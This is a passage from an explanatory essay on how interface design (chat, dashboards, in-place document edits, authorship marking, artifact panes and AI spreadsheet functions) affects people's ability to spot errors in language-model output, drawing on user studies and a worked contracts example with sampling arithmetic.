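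Another repair is to show the user what material the model is working from. Workplace chatbots often search a large collection of emails, files and calendar entries and add the results to the context before answering. If the search picks the wrong material, the answer can be accurate about that material but not answer the question. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *VizCopilot*, call such answers "irrelevantly right". Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells such a chatbot, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

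Their prototype puts a map of the available data next to the chat. The map divides the data into labelled topics, each shown as a rectangle, with a small circle for every email or file. When the user sends a prompt, the items the search retrieved light up, and the others stay visible in the background. The user can read a summary of a subtopic, open individual files, or drag a subtopic into the chat so that the next answer draws on it. If the user asked about marketing and the marketing topic stayed unlit, that would immediately suggest that something is missing.

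Fourteen people who had used Microsoft 365 Copilot tried the prototype and a plain chat version on about 10,000 items from a fictitious company. In the plain chat, participants who doubted an answer improvised tests, asking the same question again to see whether the answer changed or rephrasing it with other keywords. These tests were slow and generally didn't work. With the prototype's map, most participants were more orderly. They skimmed the answer, looked at the highlighted items and compared the two.

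The chatbot treated employees who shared a name as one person. Ten of the 14 participants noticed this by looking at the files in the map. The error was harder to catch than a missing topic because the retrieved material looked right at first. However, the study didn't measure an improvement over chat. Everyone used the plain version first, and the researchers analysed the sessions qualitatively without comparing detection rates. Participants also tended to skip the check when a prompt felt simple, and they often misjudged which prompts were simple. Some didn't trust the model-written summaries, which were meant to save them from reading the files.

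For the contracts, such a display would expose the wrong total if the model had left out two contracts because the search missed them, since 18 items would light up where the manager expected 20. If all 20 were in the context and the model added wrong, the display wouldn't show the error. It wouldn't reveal the other three errors either, because in those cases the model had the right contract but misread it or invented something. The manager could at least open the contract from the same screen, which makes the check easier.

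### Chat compared with a dashboard

Two studies by overlapping teams compared a chatbot with the kind of dashboard that factories use to monitor production, a screen of charts, tables and filters. Like a table, a dashboard keeps the data in place, shows several values at once, and lets users click on what they want to inspect, though it is not one of the four interface paradigms.

The larger study took place between December 2025 and February 2026. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, recruited 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries and assigned each of them either a GPT-4o chatbot or a dashboard. Both gave access to the same invented factory data. The participants completed three tasks, always in the same order:

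- In the first, they had to name the day in May on which the factory consumed the most.
- In the second, they had to choose the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, and a second-best choice.
- In the third, they had to assign three specialist crews to three machines, using 16 kinds of information and without choosing two machines from the same family.

The researchers scored each task's complexity by counting the pieces of information needed at each step and adding two points for every link between steps. After each task, participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration.

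| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity score | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| Extra workload with the dashboard (0 = no difference) | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy, chatbot | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Accuracy, dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Time, chatbot | 81 s | 209 s | 380 s |
| Time, dashboard | 118 s | 181 s | 339 s |

On the first task, the chatbot was better on every measure. On the other two, the differences in accuracy and time were too small to be statistically reliable, although recorded times were shorter with the dashboard. The chatbot's workload advantage shrank by more than half between the first task and the third. The paper's discussion says it disappeared, but the paper's estimates show a clear remaining gap. So on the hardest task, people with the chatbot felt less burdened even though their answers were no better.

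Figliè and colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed because harder tasks require people to compare many values at once, which is easier when the values stay on the screen. But the hardest task always came last, so the extra practice dashboard users had by then could also explain it. Accuracy on the harder tasks is also debatable, because it means agreement with a scoring formula that the researchers devised, and a manager with other priorities could reasonably have chosen differently. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the chat format, because the chatbot used AI to find and combine data for its users, while the dashboard had no AI.

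Participants also rated how likely they would be to act on the information they had received. The chatbot and dashboard groups didn't differ reliably in their willingness to act on it alone or with a colleague's second opinion. When a check with another analytical tool was added instead, chatbot users were more willing to rely on the chatbot than dashboard users were to rely on the dashboard. These ratings measure only intentions. The researchers didn't plant errors or record how often people accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot, so the results give neither a detection rate nor a measure of overreliance.

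The smaller study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), ran first, between March and June 2025. Its 20 participants, 18 of them from computer science, used both a commercial dashboard and a GPT-4o chatbot. Each person looked up a fact in two tasks and chose between options in two others. Average workload was lower with the chatbot on all four tasks, but the difference was significant only on the first. People were significantly faster with the chatbot on two tasks and significantly more accurate on one. With about ten people per interface on each task, the nonsignificant results are weak evidence that the interfaces perform equally.

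What participants said about their choices is more informative:

| When they would choose each interface | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| When speed is important | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| When they need a direct answer | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| When the task is complex | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| When they need confidence | 0 | 18 | 2 |

In the interviews, one person said of the chatbot, "you don't even need to think about it." Another felt more confident with a dashboard because it displayed the raw data. Some repeated their questions to see whether the chatbot's answers were stable, as the VizCopilot participants did. Although 12 of the 20 participants rated the chatbot more useful than the dashboard and only two rated it less useful, none chose the chatbot alone when confidence mattered. People in real jobs may behave differently when they are busy, as the research on time pressure suggests, and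 they might not open the dashboard even if they say they prefer it.

### The dispute over chat as the default

Chat became the usual way to reach a language model, and designers have objected from early on. In *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* (2023), Amelia Wattenberger argued that good tools make it clear how to use them, while an empty text box offers hardly any clues. Mollick finds chatbots suitable for quick questions but "a bad way to get real work done." Defenders can reply that chat needs no training, that it accepts requests no designer foresaw, and that users can ask it for reasons.

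The claim about training has some support. In the experiment with managers, the chatbot's clearest advantage came on the first task, when the dashboard was still unfamiliar. Participants in the smaller study said the dashboard took effort to learn, and one zoomed in on a machine and couldn't get back. Managers who rated their own data skills lowest were about 12 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot, although the planned comparison between low-skilled and high-skilled managers wasn't significant. But several people in the smaller study said the chatbot worked well only for someone who could phrase the request properly, and one would use a dashboard when they didn't yet know what to ask.

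The larger experiment probably understates this difficulty, because participants received the questions in writing. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted some or all of a task into the chat at least once, and they finished about 59 seconds faster on average than those who didn't. Outside an experiment, the manager has to come up with a well-formed question. Subramonyam and colleagues call this problem the gulf of envisioning, and a text box offers little help with it.

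Users can ask a chatbot for anything, which is an advantage over a fixed set of charts. When the dashboard didn't show a value directly, people in the smaller study had to take notes and calculate it themselves, while the chatbot could combine values on request. Eleven preferred the chatbot for problem-solving tasks and three preferred the dashboard. But a chatbot also accepts requests it handles badly, and nothing in the text box shows users which ones those are. In the larger experiment, the chatbot's lead in accuracy disappeared on the most complex task.

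The argument about reasons is weaker than it looks, because the reason a chatbot gives is also generated text and, as Lee and colleagues point out, may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. A chatbot's reply can also lead a user to drop a justified doubt, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A follow-up question helps most when the reply gives the user something to check elsewhere. If the manager asks for the exact wording and section number of the price-increase clause, she can search the contract to see whether the clause exists.

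The two sides may also disagree less about chat than it seems. Mollick prefers an agent that he messages from his phone. In one example, he asks it to check whether a graph in a presentation is up to date, and it finds a newer graph and puts it into the file. He still makes the request by chat, so he seems to object mainly to chat as the place where work arrives and stays. The mechanism supports him on that point, because a short answer is easy to read and check in a chat, while 100 values that go through five revisions are not. The two dashboard studies don't test this directly, since participants answered questions and never had to maintain a long output over many turns.

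Figliè and colleagues suggest having the chatbot answer the first question and then take the user to the matching dashboard view, where the evidence is visible. Several people in their earlier study had asked for something similar. The researchers haven't tested this combination, and they caution that moving between the chatbot and the dashboard could have its own drawbacks.

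## Documents: edits reviewed in the text

In a document, a model can change one sentence of the contracts briefing and leave the rest alone. The manager then has one current text to check instead of several versions in a transcript, and each proposed change appears where it would take effect.

### How a model edits a text in place

A language model only produces text, so the editor has to turn its reply into a change at a particular place in the document. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, describe how their experimental editor InkSync does this. (Philippe Laban also led the 2025 study of long conversations.) Suppose the briefing contains the wrong end date, "The seventh contract ends in March", and the manager writes in the editor's chat panel that the contract ends in June. The editor sends the model the current document, the conversation and an instruction to reply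 in a fixed format. The model might return this edit:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Original text | The seventh contract ends in March |
| Replacement | The seventh contract ends in June and renews automatically |
| New information? | Yes |

The editor then takes these steps:

1. It searches the document for the exact original text. If the passage isn't there, perhaps because the manager has just rewritten it, the editor drops the edit. If the passage occurs several times, the editor proposes a change only to the first occurrence, unless the model has asked for all of them.
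2. It aligns the original and the replacement word by word, looking for the fewest changes that turn one into the other.
3. It shows the result as a diff, with deleted words struck out in red and new words in green.
4. It waits for the manager to accept or dismiss the edit. If the manager accepts, the editor swaps the original passage for the replacement.

The alignment uses the Levenshtein algorithm, which builds up its answer from shorter pieces of the two sentences. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of changes that turns the first i words of the original into the first j words of the replacement. Then

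D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + s }

The three options are to delete a word, insert a word, or pair two words, where s is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. In the example, the first five words match, so D(5, 5) = 0. Swapping "March" for "June" is one change and adding "and renews automatically" is three, for a total of four. Deleting the whole sentence and inserting the new one would take 15 changes, and the diff would mark every word.

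Because the editor makes the swap itself, nothing outside the matched passage can change. The manager doesn't have to compare the rest of the page with an earlier version, as they would have to after a full rewrite in a chat. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025) describe a prototype they built in 2023 that lacked this protection, because its model had to return the entire text even for a minor change. Their next prototype used targeted edits.

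If the model rewrites a whole paragraph, the diff is nearly all red and green and hardly easier to read than two separate versions. Laban and colleagues therefore instructed the model to prefer small edits with a few words of context. Small edits give the user finer control but require more decisions. InkSync also has a button that accepts all the edits from a chat reply at once.

### What a diff cannot show

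A diff compares the new text with the old text but doesn't check either against the contracts. In the example, the manager asked for a different month, and the model also added a claim about renewal. The diff shows the claim in green, so the manager is more likely to notice it than in a rewritten page with no changes marked. But the claim looks the same whether or not the contract has a renewal clause, so the manager still has to open the contract to check.

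A diff doesn't mark errors that were already in the text. If the manager asks for a more formal tone, the diff may mark a dozen phrases but not the total, which omits two contracts. The manager could review every mark carefully and still send out the wrong total. A diff marks words that the model removes, but not information missing from both versions, such as a notice deadline next week.

A correct edit can make another sentence false. If the briefing also states that no contract ends between April and September, the new date contradicts it. The false sentence stays unmarked unless the model also proposes an edit to it.

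### Warnings and audits in InkSync

Before testing InkSync, Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 professionals in the United States, including engineers, salespeople and technical writers. About 80 per cent used chatbots to help edit documents. When a chatbot returned a new version of a document, 86 per cent worked parts of it into their own draft by hand and 17 per cent copied the whole version (respondents could give more than one answer). About 60 per cent used an outside tool, such as a search engine, to verify information the model had introduced. The answers are self-reported, and respondents volunteered through an online messaging platform.

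With InkSync, people don't have to merge two drafts. In the first study, participants edited emails from a fictional travel agency, correcting the language and adding suggestions suited to the customer and destination, such as restaurants in New York for someone who loves food. Participants used three of six interfaces, spending about five minutes on each. The researchers analysed data from 52 people and checked 192 emails for factual errors. Major errors included suggesting a swim at Iguazu Falls, where swimming is prohibited, and recommending cycling to a customer with limited mobility.

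| Interface | Language problems left | Tailored suggestions | Emails with a minor factual error | Emails with a major factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 | 26% | 9% |
| Chat with plain replies | 12.8 | 4.3 | 21% | 17% |
| Chat that proposes edits in the text | 11.6 | 5.5 | 50% | 17% |
| Comments and alternative wordings for selected text | 12.0 | 5.1 | 25% | 16% |
| Automatic language checker | 7.0 | 1.5 | 22% | 3% |
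| All the editing tools together | 5.2 | 4.9 | 23% | 9% |

Comparing the two chat interfaces best isolates the effect of in-place edits. People with plain chat replies edited more slowly than everyone else, including those without AI, probably because they had to move suggestions into the email themselves. They rated the ease of integrating suggestions 3.2 out of five, compared with 4.3 among people who received edits in the text. The small advantages of in-place edits in language and tailoring were not statistically significant.

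In-place edits did not appear to make the emails more accurate. Major errors were equally common with both kinds of chat, and minor errors were more common when the chat proposed edits in the text. The difference in minor errors may well be due to chance, since each interface had only about 30 emails, and the version with all the tools included the same chat but had far fewer minor errors. The counts are also too low, because the researchers checked only the possible errors that GPT-4 had listed.

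The second study tested features aimed at false statements. When the model flags an edit as new information, InkSync warns the user that it is unverified and offers a "Verify" button. Clicking it produces a few search queries, which open in a web browser. The model only has to detect that a claim goes beyond what the document contains, which is easier than determining whether the claim is true. On a sample of 200 edits, the researchers agreed with GPT-4's flag 97.5 per cent of the time.

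Thirty-five participants again edited travel emails, this time about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers expected them to know less well. To guarantee enough errors, the researchers told the model to insert subtle falsehoods into every other reply. Participants had no help with verification in one task and had the warnings and the button in another.

| Average per session | Without warnings | With warnings and verification |
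|---|---|---|
| Accurate edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Verifications started | 0 | 2.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The share of inaccurate edits that people kept out nearly doubled, a statistically significant difference. The number they accepted fell from 2.3 to 1.7, or by about 26 per cent. The paper's introduction instead reports a 44 per cent reduction in accepted inaccuracies, but that figure seems to be the share kept out.

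Even with the warnings, people accepted more than half of the false edits. They started about two verifications for every six suggestions. A verification took 44 seconds on average, so two took almost a third of the five minutes. Lack of time may therefore have limited how much they checked as much as trust did.

In a third task, participants spent five minutes auditing an email from the earlier tasks. The audit view highlighted all the surviving text from the model, in yellow if it introduced new information and in grey if it didn't, and participants marked each piece as verified, incorrect or uncertain. For emails written with warnings and then audited, participants kept out or caught 73 per cent of the inaccurate edits. If the usual 43.5 per cent were kept out during writing, the audit caught about half of the remaining errors. Some of this benefit probably came from having five minutes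 set aside for checking. The study had no audit without highlighting, so it can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the highlighting.

The results also don't include how many accurate edits people dismissed, so some of the improvement could reflect a general reluctance to accept suggestions. If participants did the tasks in the order the paper lists them, they also had some practice at spotting falsehoods before they saw the first warning.

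Both studies used the GPT-4 of 2023 and emails of 100 to 400 words. Half of the suggestions in the second study were false, so about half of the warnings about new information were warranted. If only three in 100 new facts were false, as in the contracts table, 97 of every 100 warnings would be about correct facts. The studies don't show whether people would keep clicking "Verify" then. Web searches also wouldn't help the purchasing manager, who needs a link to the clause in the contract. The later discussion of citations covers such links.

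### Selecting the part to change

An editor can also set the location of a change before the model generates it. In DirectGPT, the system that Masson and colleagues compared with ChatGPT, a user can select the words "a White Rabbit" in a story and type "add description of its tail". The selection pulses while the model works, and the editor then replaces those words and highlights the new ones. When a word appears several times, the user can select the one they mean instead of having to explain which one it is.

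Masson and colleagues make the editor enforce the boundary instead of relying on the model to stay within it. InkSync's comments are less strict. The user selects a passage and opens a small conversation about it, and the editor instructs the model to focus on that passage and the text nearby. This still seems to leave less to review than the general chat does. In the first InkSync study, the model proposed two or more edits in 9 per cent of its replies to comments and in 27 per cent of those in the general chat. People also tend to ask for smaller changes in a comment, which would explain part of the difference.

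Participants found it just as easy to indicate a location in InkSync's general chat as in a comment. Laban and colleagues suggest that the emails may have been too short for selecting text to make a difference. In a 20-page report, a description such as "the second paragraph on renewals" is harder to write, and the model is more likely to pick the wrong passage.

Selecting part of the briefing doesn't protect the manager from errors elsewhere in it. If the manager selects only the sentence about the seventh contract, the total stays wrong, and the editor may prevent the model from fixing it.

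### Tracking who wrote which words

A diff disappears once the user accepts the edit. After 30 accepted edits, the page doesn't show which sentences came from the model, and the manager may not remember. Provenance in a document means keeping a record of those sentences.

Ocampo and colleagues tested a shared text editor in two studies. In the first, at a Sydney museum in 2023, 23 visitors wrote short science-fiction stories with GPT-3.5, using either a chat alone or a chat beside the editor. People with the editor were more likely to report that the story contained their own words, though none of the differences in ratings were statistically significant. In the second study, in 2024, 25 participants used an improved prototype in which GPT-4o could insert, change and delete passages in the shared text by itself. This study had no comparison group.

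Twenty of the 25 participants enjoyed it, but several couldn't tell what the model had done. One was "not quite sure which parts were mine". Another had to read slowly through the whole text to find the changes. A third had asked for a grammar check and wanted a list of the corrections to double-check them. The prototype had an undo button, but at least one participant overlooked it, and undo only helps people who know there is a change to reverse.

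InkSync's audit view depends on tracking who wrote each character. When the user accepts an edit, the editor labels the inserted characters as the model's and links them to that edit. Characters that the user types count as the user's. Each time the document is saved, the editor aligns the old and new versions character by character to find where the labelled characters have moved. If the user accepts a sentence and later rewrites the middle, the audit view highlights only its beginning and end.

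LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts about AI, introduced a simpler kind of marking in 2026. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, authors must put model output in a separate block whose header names the model. Text counts as model output if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a person wrote it and a model substantially revised it. Text that a model only lightly edited doesn't count, and neither does a person's own account of facts or arguments found with a model's help. One reason the site gives for the policy is that a model's edits often add qualifiers or swap words in ways that change the meaning, and authors can miss these changes.

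The same editor lets authors give an AI agent permission either to edit a draft or only to comment on it. An agent with edit permission can change the text directly, while one with comment permission can only leave remarks and suggested edits, which the author accepts or rejects one at a time. The sharing setting therefore determines whether the author can review each change before it enters the text.

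The site's readers disagreed about the blocks. The main visual difference was a change of typeface, and one reader called them "utterly visually indistinguishable from the regular content". Another missed that part of the announcement was in a block and almost complained that the announcement broke its own rule. Someone using a feed reader saw no marking. The designers had made the blocks subtle so that curious readers could look up who wrote a passage without constant interruption. This may suit readers of an essay, but someone auditing a briefing needs marks that are hard to miss.

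Some writers also objected to having only two categories. One writer dictates rough drafts, has a model tidy them and then edits the result. He worried that readers would take a label as a sign of poor quality and skip the text, and he suggested a scale of AI involvement instead. A site administrator replied that a label such as "50% AI written" wouldn't tell readers which statements reflect what a person thinks or has experienced. The administrator also doubted that authors could reliably judge whether they stood behind every sentence as if they had written it.

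Knowing who wrote a passage gives someone checking a document at best a clue to where errors might be. In the first InkSync study, 9 per cent of emails written without AI contained a major factual error. Authorship marks are most useful in a mixed document, where an auditor can use them to find the passages that nobody has thought through. If the model wrote the whole contracts briefing, every sentence would carry the same mark, and the marks would not help the auditor decide what to check first.

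### Documents beside the chat

An artifact pane beside the chat holds only the current text, while requests and discarded ideas stay in the conversation. Users couldn't always edit that text by hand. Ocampo and colleagues note that in September 2024, only the model could change the contents of Claude Artifacts.

ChatGPT Canvas followed in October 2024. Its product manager, Daniel Levine, called the chat interface "a bit limiting" for projects that need revisions in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Canvas challenging Claude Artifacts*. OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* explains that users could edit the text themselves or highlight a section to show the model where to focus. At first, they could not see what the model had changed. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT's Canvas now shows tracked changes* reports that OpenAI then added a button to show the latest additions in green and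 deletions in red.

OpenAI has since moved documents back into the conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*, OpenAI removed Canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking in May 2026, and paying users could reach it only through older models for a limited time. In October 2026, asking for a canvas produced a "writing block" instead, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Canvas in 2026* (2026). AI Toolbox sells an add-on for organising ChatGPT conversations, so it benefits if users find them hard to manage, but its account agrees with OpenAI's documentation.

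A writing block is an editable draft inside a chat reply. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* explains that users can edit the text directly, ask for a revision of a selected passage or the whole draft, and open the block in a full-screen view. ChatGPT can use the latest version when it answers follow-up questions. The help page lists undo and redo for recent AI edits but doesn't mention a way to see what changed. Users can undo an edit they recognize as wrong, but they may not notice an unrequested change to a date.

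A screenwriter's post on OpenAI's community forum, *Canvas again*, describes what the writer lost in the move from Canvas to writing blocks. In long projects, the chat might contain five solutions to a plot problem, while the canvas contained only the one the writer had accepted. Writing blocks get buried as the conversation continues, and reproducing the whole block after each revision leaves several competing versions. The writer also admits that Canvas sometimes edited the document when the writer was only discussing a change. A reply to the post gives no timeline for a successor.

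This is one person's experience, and users who revise the same block in place may avoid some of the duplication. But the complaint matches how old versions of the contracts table accumulate in a chat.

### More directing, less visible checking

A separate, finished-looking document might also change how people behave. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, examined this in its AI Fluency Index. The researchers analysed 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. They looked for 11 behaviours that they considered signs of skilled use, such as giving examples or questioning the model's reasoning. In 1,209 of the conversations, the model produced an artifact, which here could be code or an interactive tool as well as a document.

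| Behaviour | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning the model's reasoning | −3.1 |

People steered the model more but visibly verified its output less when it made an artifact. Conversations in which people refined the work were 5.6 times as likely as others to include a question about the model's reasoning, and four times as likely to include a remark about missing context. Refinement was more common with artifacts, so one might have expected more checking there too.

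Anthropic offers several explanations. A polished result may look finished, so people stop questioning it. But artifacts may serve tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a web page. People may also check them in ways that leave no trace in the conversation, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Correcting a sentence by hand in the pane could be another. If the purchasing manager opens the seventh contract, sees the right date and types it into the briefing, the manager has successfully checked the output, but a search of the chat messages wouldn't find that check.

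The index doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it compares different people doing different tasks. It is correlational and covers only one company's users, who probably include many early adopters. Claude Sonnet 4, another of Anthropic's models, classified each behaviour as present or absent, with no partial cases. The index also doesn't record whether the artifacts contained errors, so it gives no detection rate. To find out whether the pane itself reduces checking, researchers would have to give people the same task with the same planted errors, showing the text to some in an artifact and to others in an ordinary chat reply.

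## Spreadsheets and tables: one output per cell

In a spreadsheet, every output has its own cell. When the purchasing manager corrects one end date, the other 99 values stay the same, and any formula that uses the date updates automatically. This makes steering the output easier than in a chat. But a wrong value also affects every formula that uses it, so a single error can lead to dozens more.

### Three ways to fill a cell

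A model can fill cells in three ways:

- The model writes an ordinary formula, such as =SUM(C2:C21), and the spreadsheet program calculates the result.
- The cell holds a formula that calls the model. The formula sends a prompt, along with the contents of any cells the user has listed, and displays the model's reply as the cell's value.
- In a document grid, each row is a document and each column is a question. The software puts every question to the model for every document. Elicit, a tool for reviewing research papers, works like this.

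An ordinary formula always gives the same result from the same inputs, whoever wrote it, and anyone can click on the cell to read it. Suppose the 20 contracts are in rows 2 to 21, with the annual amounts in column C, and the model writes =SUM(C2:C19). The total leaves out two contracts, as the briefing's total did, but now the manager can see from the formula that the range stops two rows early. The manager still has to look at the formula and know enough about formulas to notice the error. If the user copies a faulty formula down a column, the mistake can repeat in every row.

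A formula that calls the model is harder to inspect. Microsoft began testing one in Excel in August 2025. Its help page, *COPILOT Function*, gives the example =COPILOT("Classify", B1:B10, "into one of the following categories", A1:A4), which joins the four parts into one prompt. A reader can check the prompt and the cells it refers to, but not how the model got from them to its answer. Microsoft warns that results may change over time even if the prompt and the cells stay the same. Users can prevent this by pasting the results back as plain values, but the cell then no longer contains the prompt.

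The function also receives only the cells that the user lists. In Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands*, someone enters the prompt "sum the numbers above" and gets 15, a figure that the testers couldn't explain. This probably happened because the prompt listed no cells, so the model had no numbers to add. An ordinary SUM over empty cells would have returned zero, which looks more suspicious than a plausible total like 15.

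Google Sheets has a similar function, AI, which can generate text, summarise, sort entries into categories and judge sentiment, according to Google's *Generate data with AI function in Sheets now available* (2025). The user selects the cells, clicks "Generate and Insert", and refreshes the output as a separate step, so a value that the manager has already checked should not change until someone refreshes it. Google says one click can fill up to 350 selected cells, so the manager could generate all 100 values before reading any of them. Google's instructions of April 2025 also noted that the version history credits inserted content to the user, so someone who later searched the history for the model's values wouldn't find them marked.

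In a document grid, the user fixes the columns in advance. When the model chooses them, they can change between runs. Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *TEN*, gave a model the same text about baseball seats twice and asked for a table. One run produced seven columns and the other five, with section, row and seat merged into one column and part of a description cut off. A grid also makes a skipped document visible as an empty row. Roig found much more fabrication with long collections of documents than with short ones, so software that sends the model one document at a time may prevent some errors. The answers can still change from run to run. To check one, the user has to open the document in that row, though some tools link the cell to the passage, as discussed under citations.

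| | What stays the same | What the user can inspect | Where errors tend to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula that the model wrote | The result, as long as the inputs do | The whole calculation | In every row, or in every row of a certain type |
| Formula that calls the model | The prompt | The prompt and the cells it uses | In scattered cells |
| Document grid | The question for each column | The question and the document | In scattered cells, or down a whole column if the model misreads the question |

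### Microsoft's advice about its own function

Microsoft recommended the COPILOT function for work such as summarising feedback, classifying comments and making up sample data. On its help page, it advised against using the function for numerical calculations and told users to choose ordinary formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". It also advised against using the function to look up data elsewhere in the workbook, for questions that depend on other files, or for "Tasks with legal, regulatory or compliance implications".

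The contracts table fails nearly all of these tests. The contracts are in other files, so the manager would have to paste their text into cells first. The briefing needs a correct sum, and notice periods and price increases are legal terms. The help page's advice is sensible, but a user has to find the page to read it. The tooltip on each call showed only the same warning that the content may be incorrect, whether the answer was right or wrong.

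Excel's =COPILOT function never left preview. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), a notice dated 13 August, said the function would be withdrawn on 14 September 2026 and that users could use the Copilot side pane instead. TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* reports that Microsoft had planned the full launch for January 2027. The withdrawal fits a wider move towards chat. According to Microsoft's *Copilot entry point changes in Excel* (2026), a pane on the right had already become the main way to reach Copilot.

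Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* rejects the side pane as a replacement for the COPILOT function. A formula stays in the workbook, recalculates when its inputs change, and is visible to anyone who opens the file, while a person has to read a chat answer, judge it and paste it in. Whether oversight suffers is less clear. Pasting requires a person to handle the output before it enters the cell, which the function didn't, but it leaves a value with no record of the prompt that produced it. Pasting isn't always required, either. Diario TI's *Microsoft descontinuará la función COPILOT integrada en las celdas de Excel* lists a side-pane mode in which Copilot edits the workbook itself, along with modes for planning the work and for keeping the answer in the chat.

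### The contracts in a grid

The contracts table has 20 rows and five columns. These four rows contain all three wrong values:

| Row | A: Supplier | B: End date | C: Annual amount | D: Notice period | E: Price increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Harrow Print | 30 Sep 2027 | $31,500 | 60 days | None |
| 8 | Calder Freight | 31 Mar 2027 | $84,000 | 90 days | Up to 2% a year |
| 13 | Novak Tools | 31 Dec 2027 | $50,000 | 90 days | None |
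| 17 | Linden Cleaning | 31 May 2028 | $18,200 | 30 days | Up to 3% a year |

Some of the cells are wrong but look the same as those around them. In fact, Calder Freight's contract ends on 30 June, Novak Tools charges €50,000, and Linden Cleaning's contract has no clause on price increases.

Values that break a column's pattern are easy to spot. If the model had written 2017 instead of 2027, dropped a zero from an amount or left a cell blank, the manager would probably notice while scrolling, and sorting the column would bring the oddest values to the top. But the errors here fit the pattern. Most of the amounts are in dollars, so the wrong dollar sign blends in, while the correct euro sign would have stood out and might have prompted a check. Models tend to fill gaps with typical values, as the research on masked contract clauses suggested, so their errors can be hard to spot by scanning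 a column.

Reading across a row helps catch other errors. A manager who knows that Novak Tools is a European company may wonder about the dollar sign, and one who negotiated with Linden Cleaning may remember that nobody discussed price increases. The manager already has this knowledge, and the grid only helps them recall it by placing the value next to the company's name.

### How one wrong cell spreads

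The manager adds four calculations to the table: a notice deadline for each contract, the total annual spending, each supplier's share of that total, and the number of contracts that allow price increases. All four formulas are correct.

The deadline for Calder Freight is the end date minus 90 days. The wrong end date gives 31 December 2026 instead of 1 April 2027. A manager who opens the table in January will conclude that it is too late to cancel and let the contract run on. The currency error affects more cells. If a euro is worth $1.10, Novak Tools costs $55,000 and the total is $5,000 too low. Every share uses the total, so all 20 shares are wrong, most by too little for anyone to notice. The invented clause makes the count of contracts with price increases one too high.

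Three wrong values have produced 23 wrong results: one deadline, one total, 20 shares and one count. Checking the formulas wouldn't reveal any of these errors.

Corrections spread in the same way. When the manager changes C13 to $55,000, the total and all 20 shares update at once. In a document, someone would have to find every sentence that mentions the old total. But the derived cells only update if they contain formulas. If a model has entered the total as a plain number, it will stay wrong after the correction, and it will look the same as a calculated total until somebody clicks on the cell.

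A failed cell can also affect others. A single model call in Excel could fill a whole block of cells, and Office Watch warned that if one of these formulas stopped working, it could blank out values that other formulas relied on. A plausible wrong number does more damage than an empty block because the formulas that rely on it keep working, so the error is easier to miss.

### What a sample of cells can reveal

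A grid makes it easy to choose cells at random and to keep track of which ones have been through a check. How much this helps depends on what the manager wants to find out. If 3 of 100 values are wrong and the manager checks k of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − [(100 − k)(99 − k)(98 − k)] / (100 × 99 × 98)

and the chance of finding all three is

[k(k − 1)(k − 2)] / (100 × 99 × 98)

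| Values checked | Time at two minutes each | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 27% | Under 0.1% |
| 30 | 1 hour | 66% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 88% | 12% |
| 90 | 3 hours | 99.9% | 73% |

Checking half the table will probably show that it contains errors but will most likely miss at least one of them. These figures also assume that the manager recognises every error in the sample. If the manager has only an 80 per cent chance of recognising each one, the chance of finding at least one error with 50 checks falls from 88 to 79 per cent.

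A sample is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether the table needs a full check, but a poor way to clean it. Finding one error among the first ten values should worry the manager a good deal, but finding none is only weak evidence that the rest of the table is correct.

Sampling works much better when the errors have a common cause. If every contract renews automatically and the model has read "end date" as the end of the first term throughout, all 20 dates in column B are wrong, and checking one can reveal the mistake. The same is true of a faulty formula copied down a column. Checking one value from each column is a good start, since the five checks take ten minutes and can expose a misread question that affects 20 cells.

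Some formulas work for most rows and fail for a few. Someone might ask for initials made from first, middle and last names and get a formula that fails whenever there is no middle name. A small random check will probably miss those rows. It is better to group the rows by how the formula handles them, which software can do automatically, and check one row from each group.

### Co-audit tools

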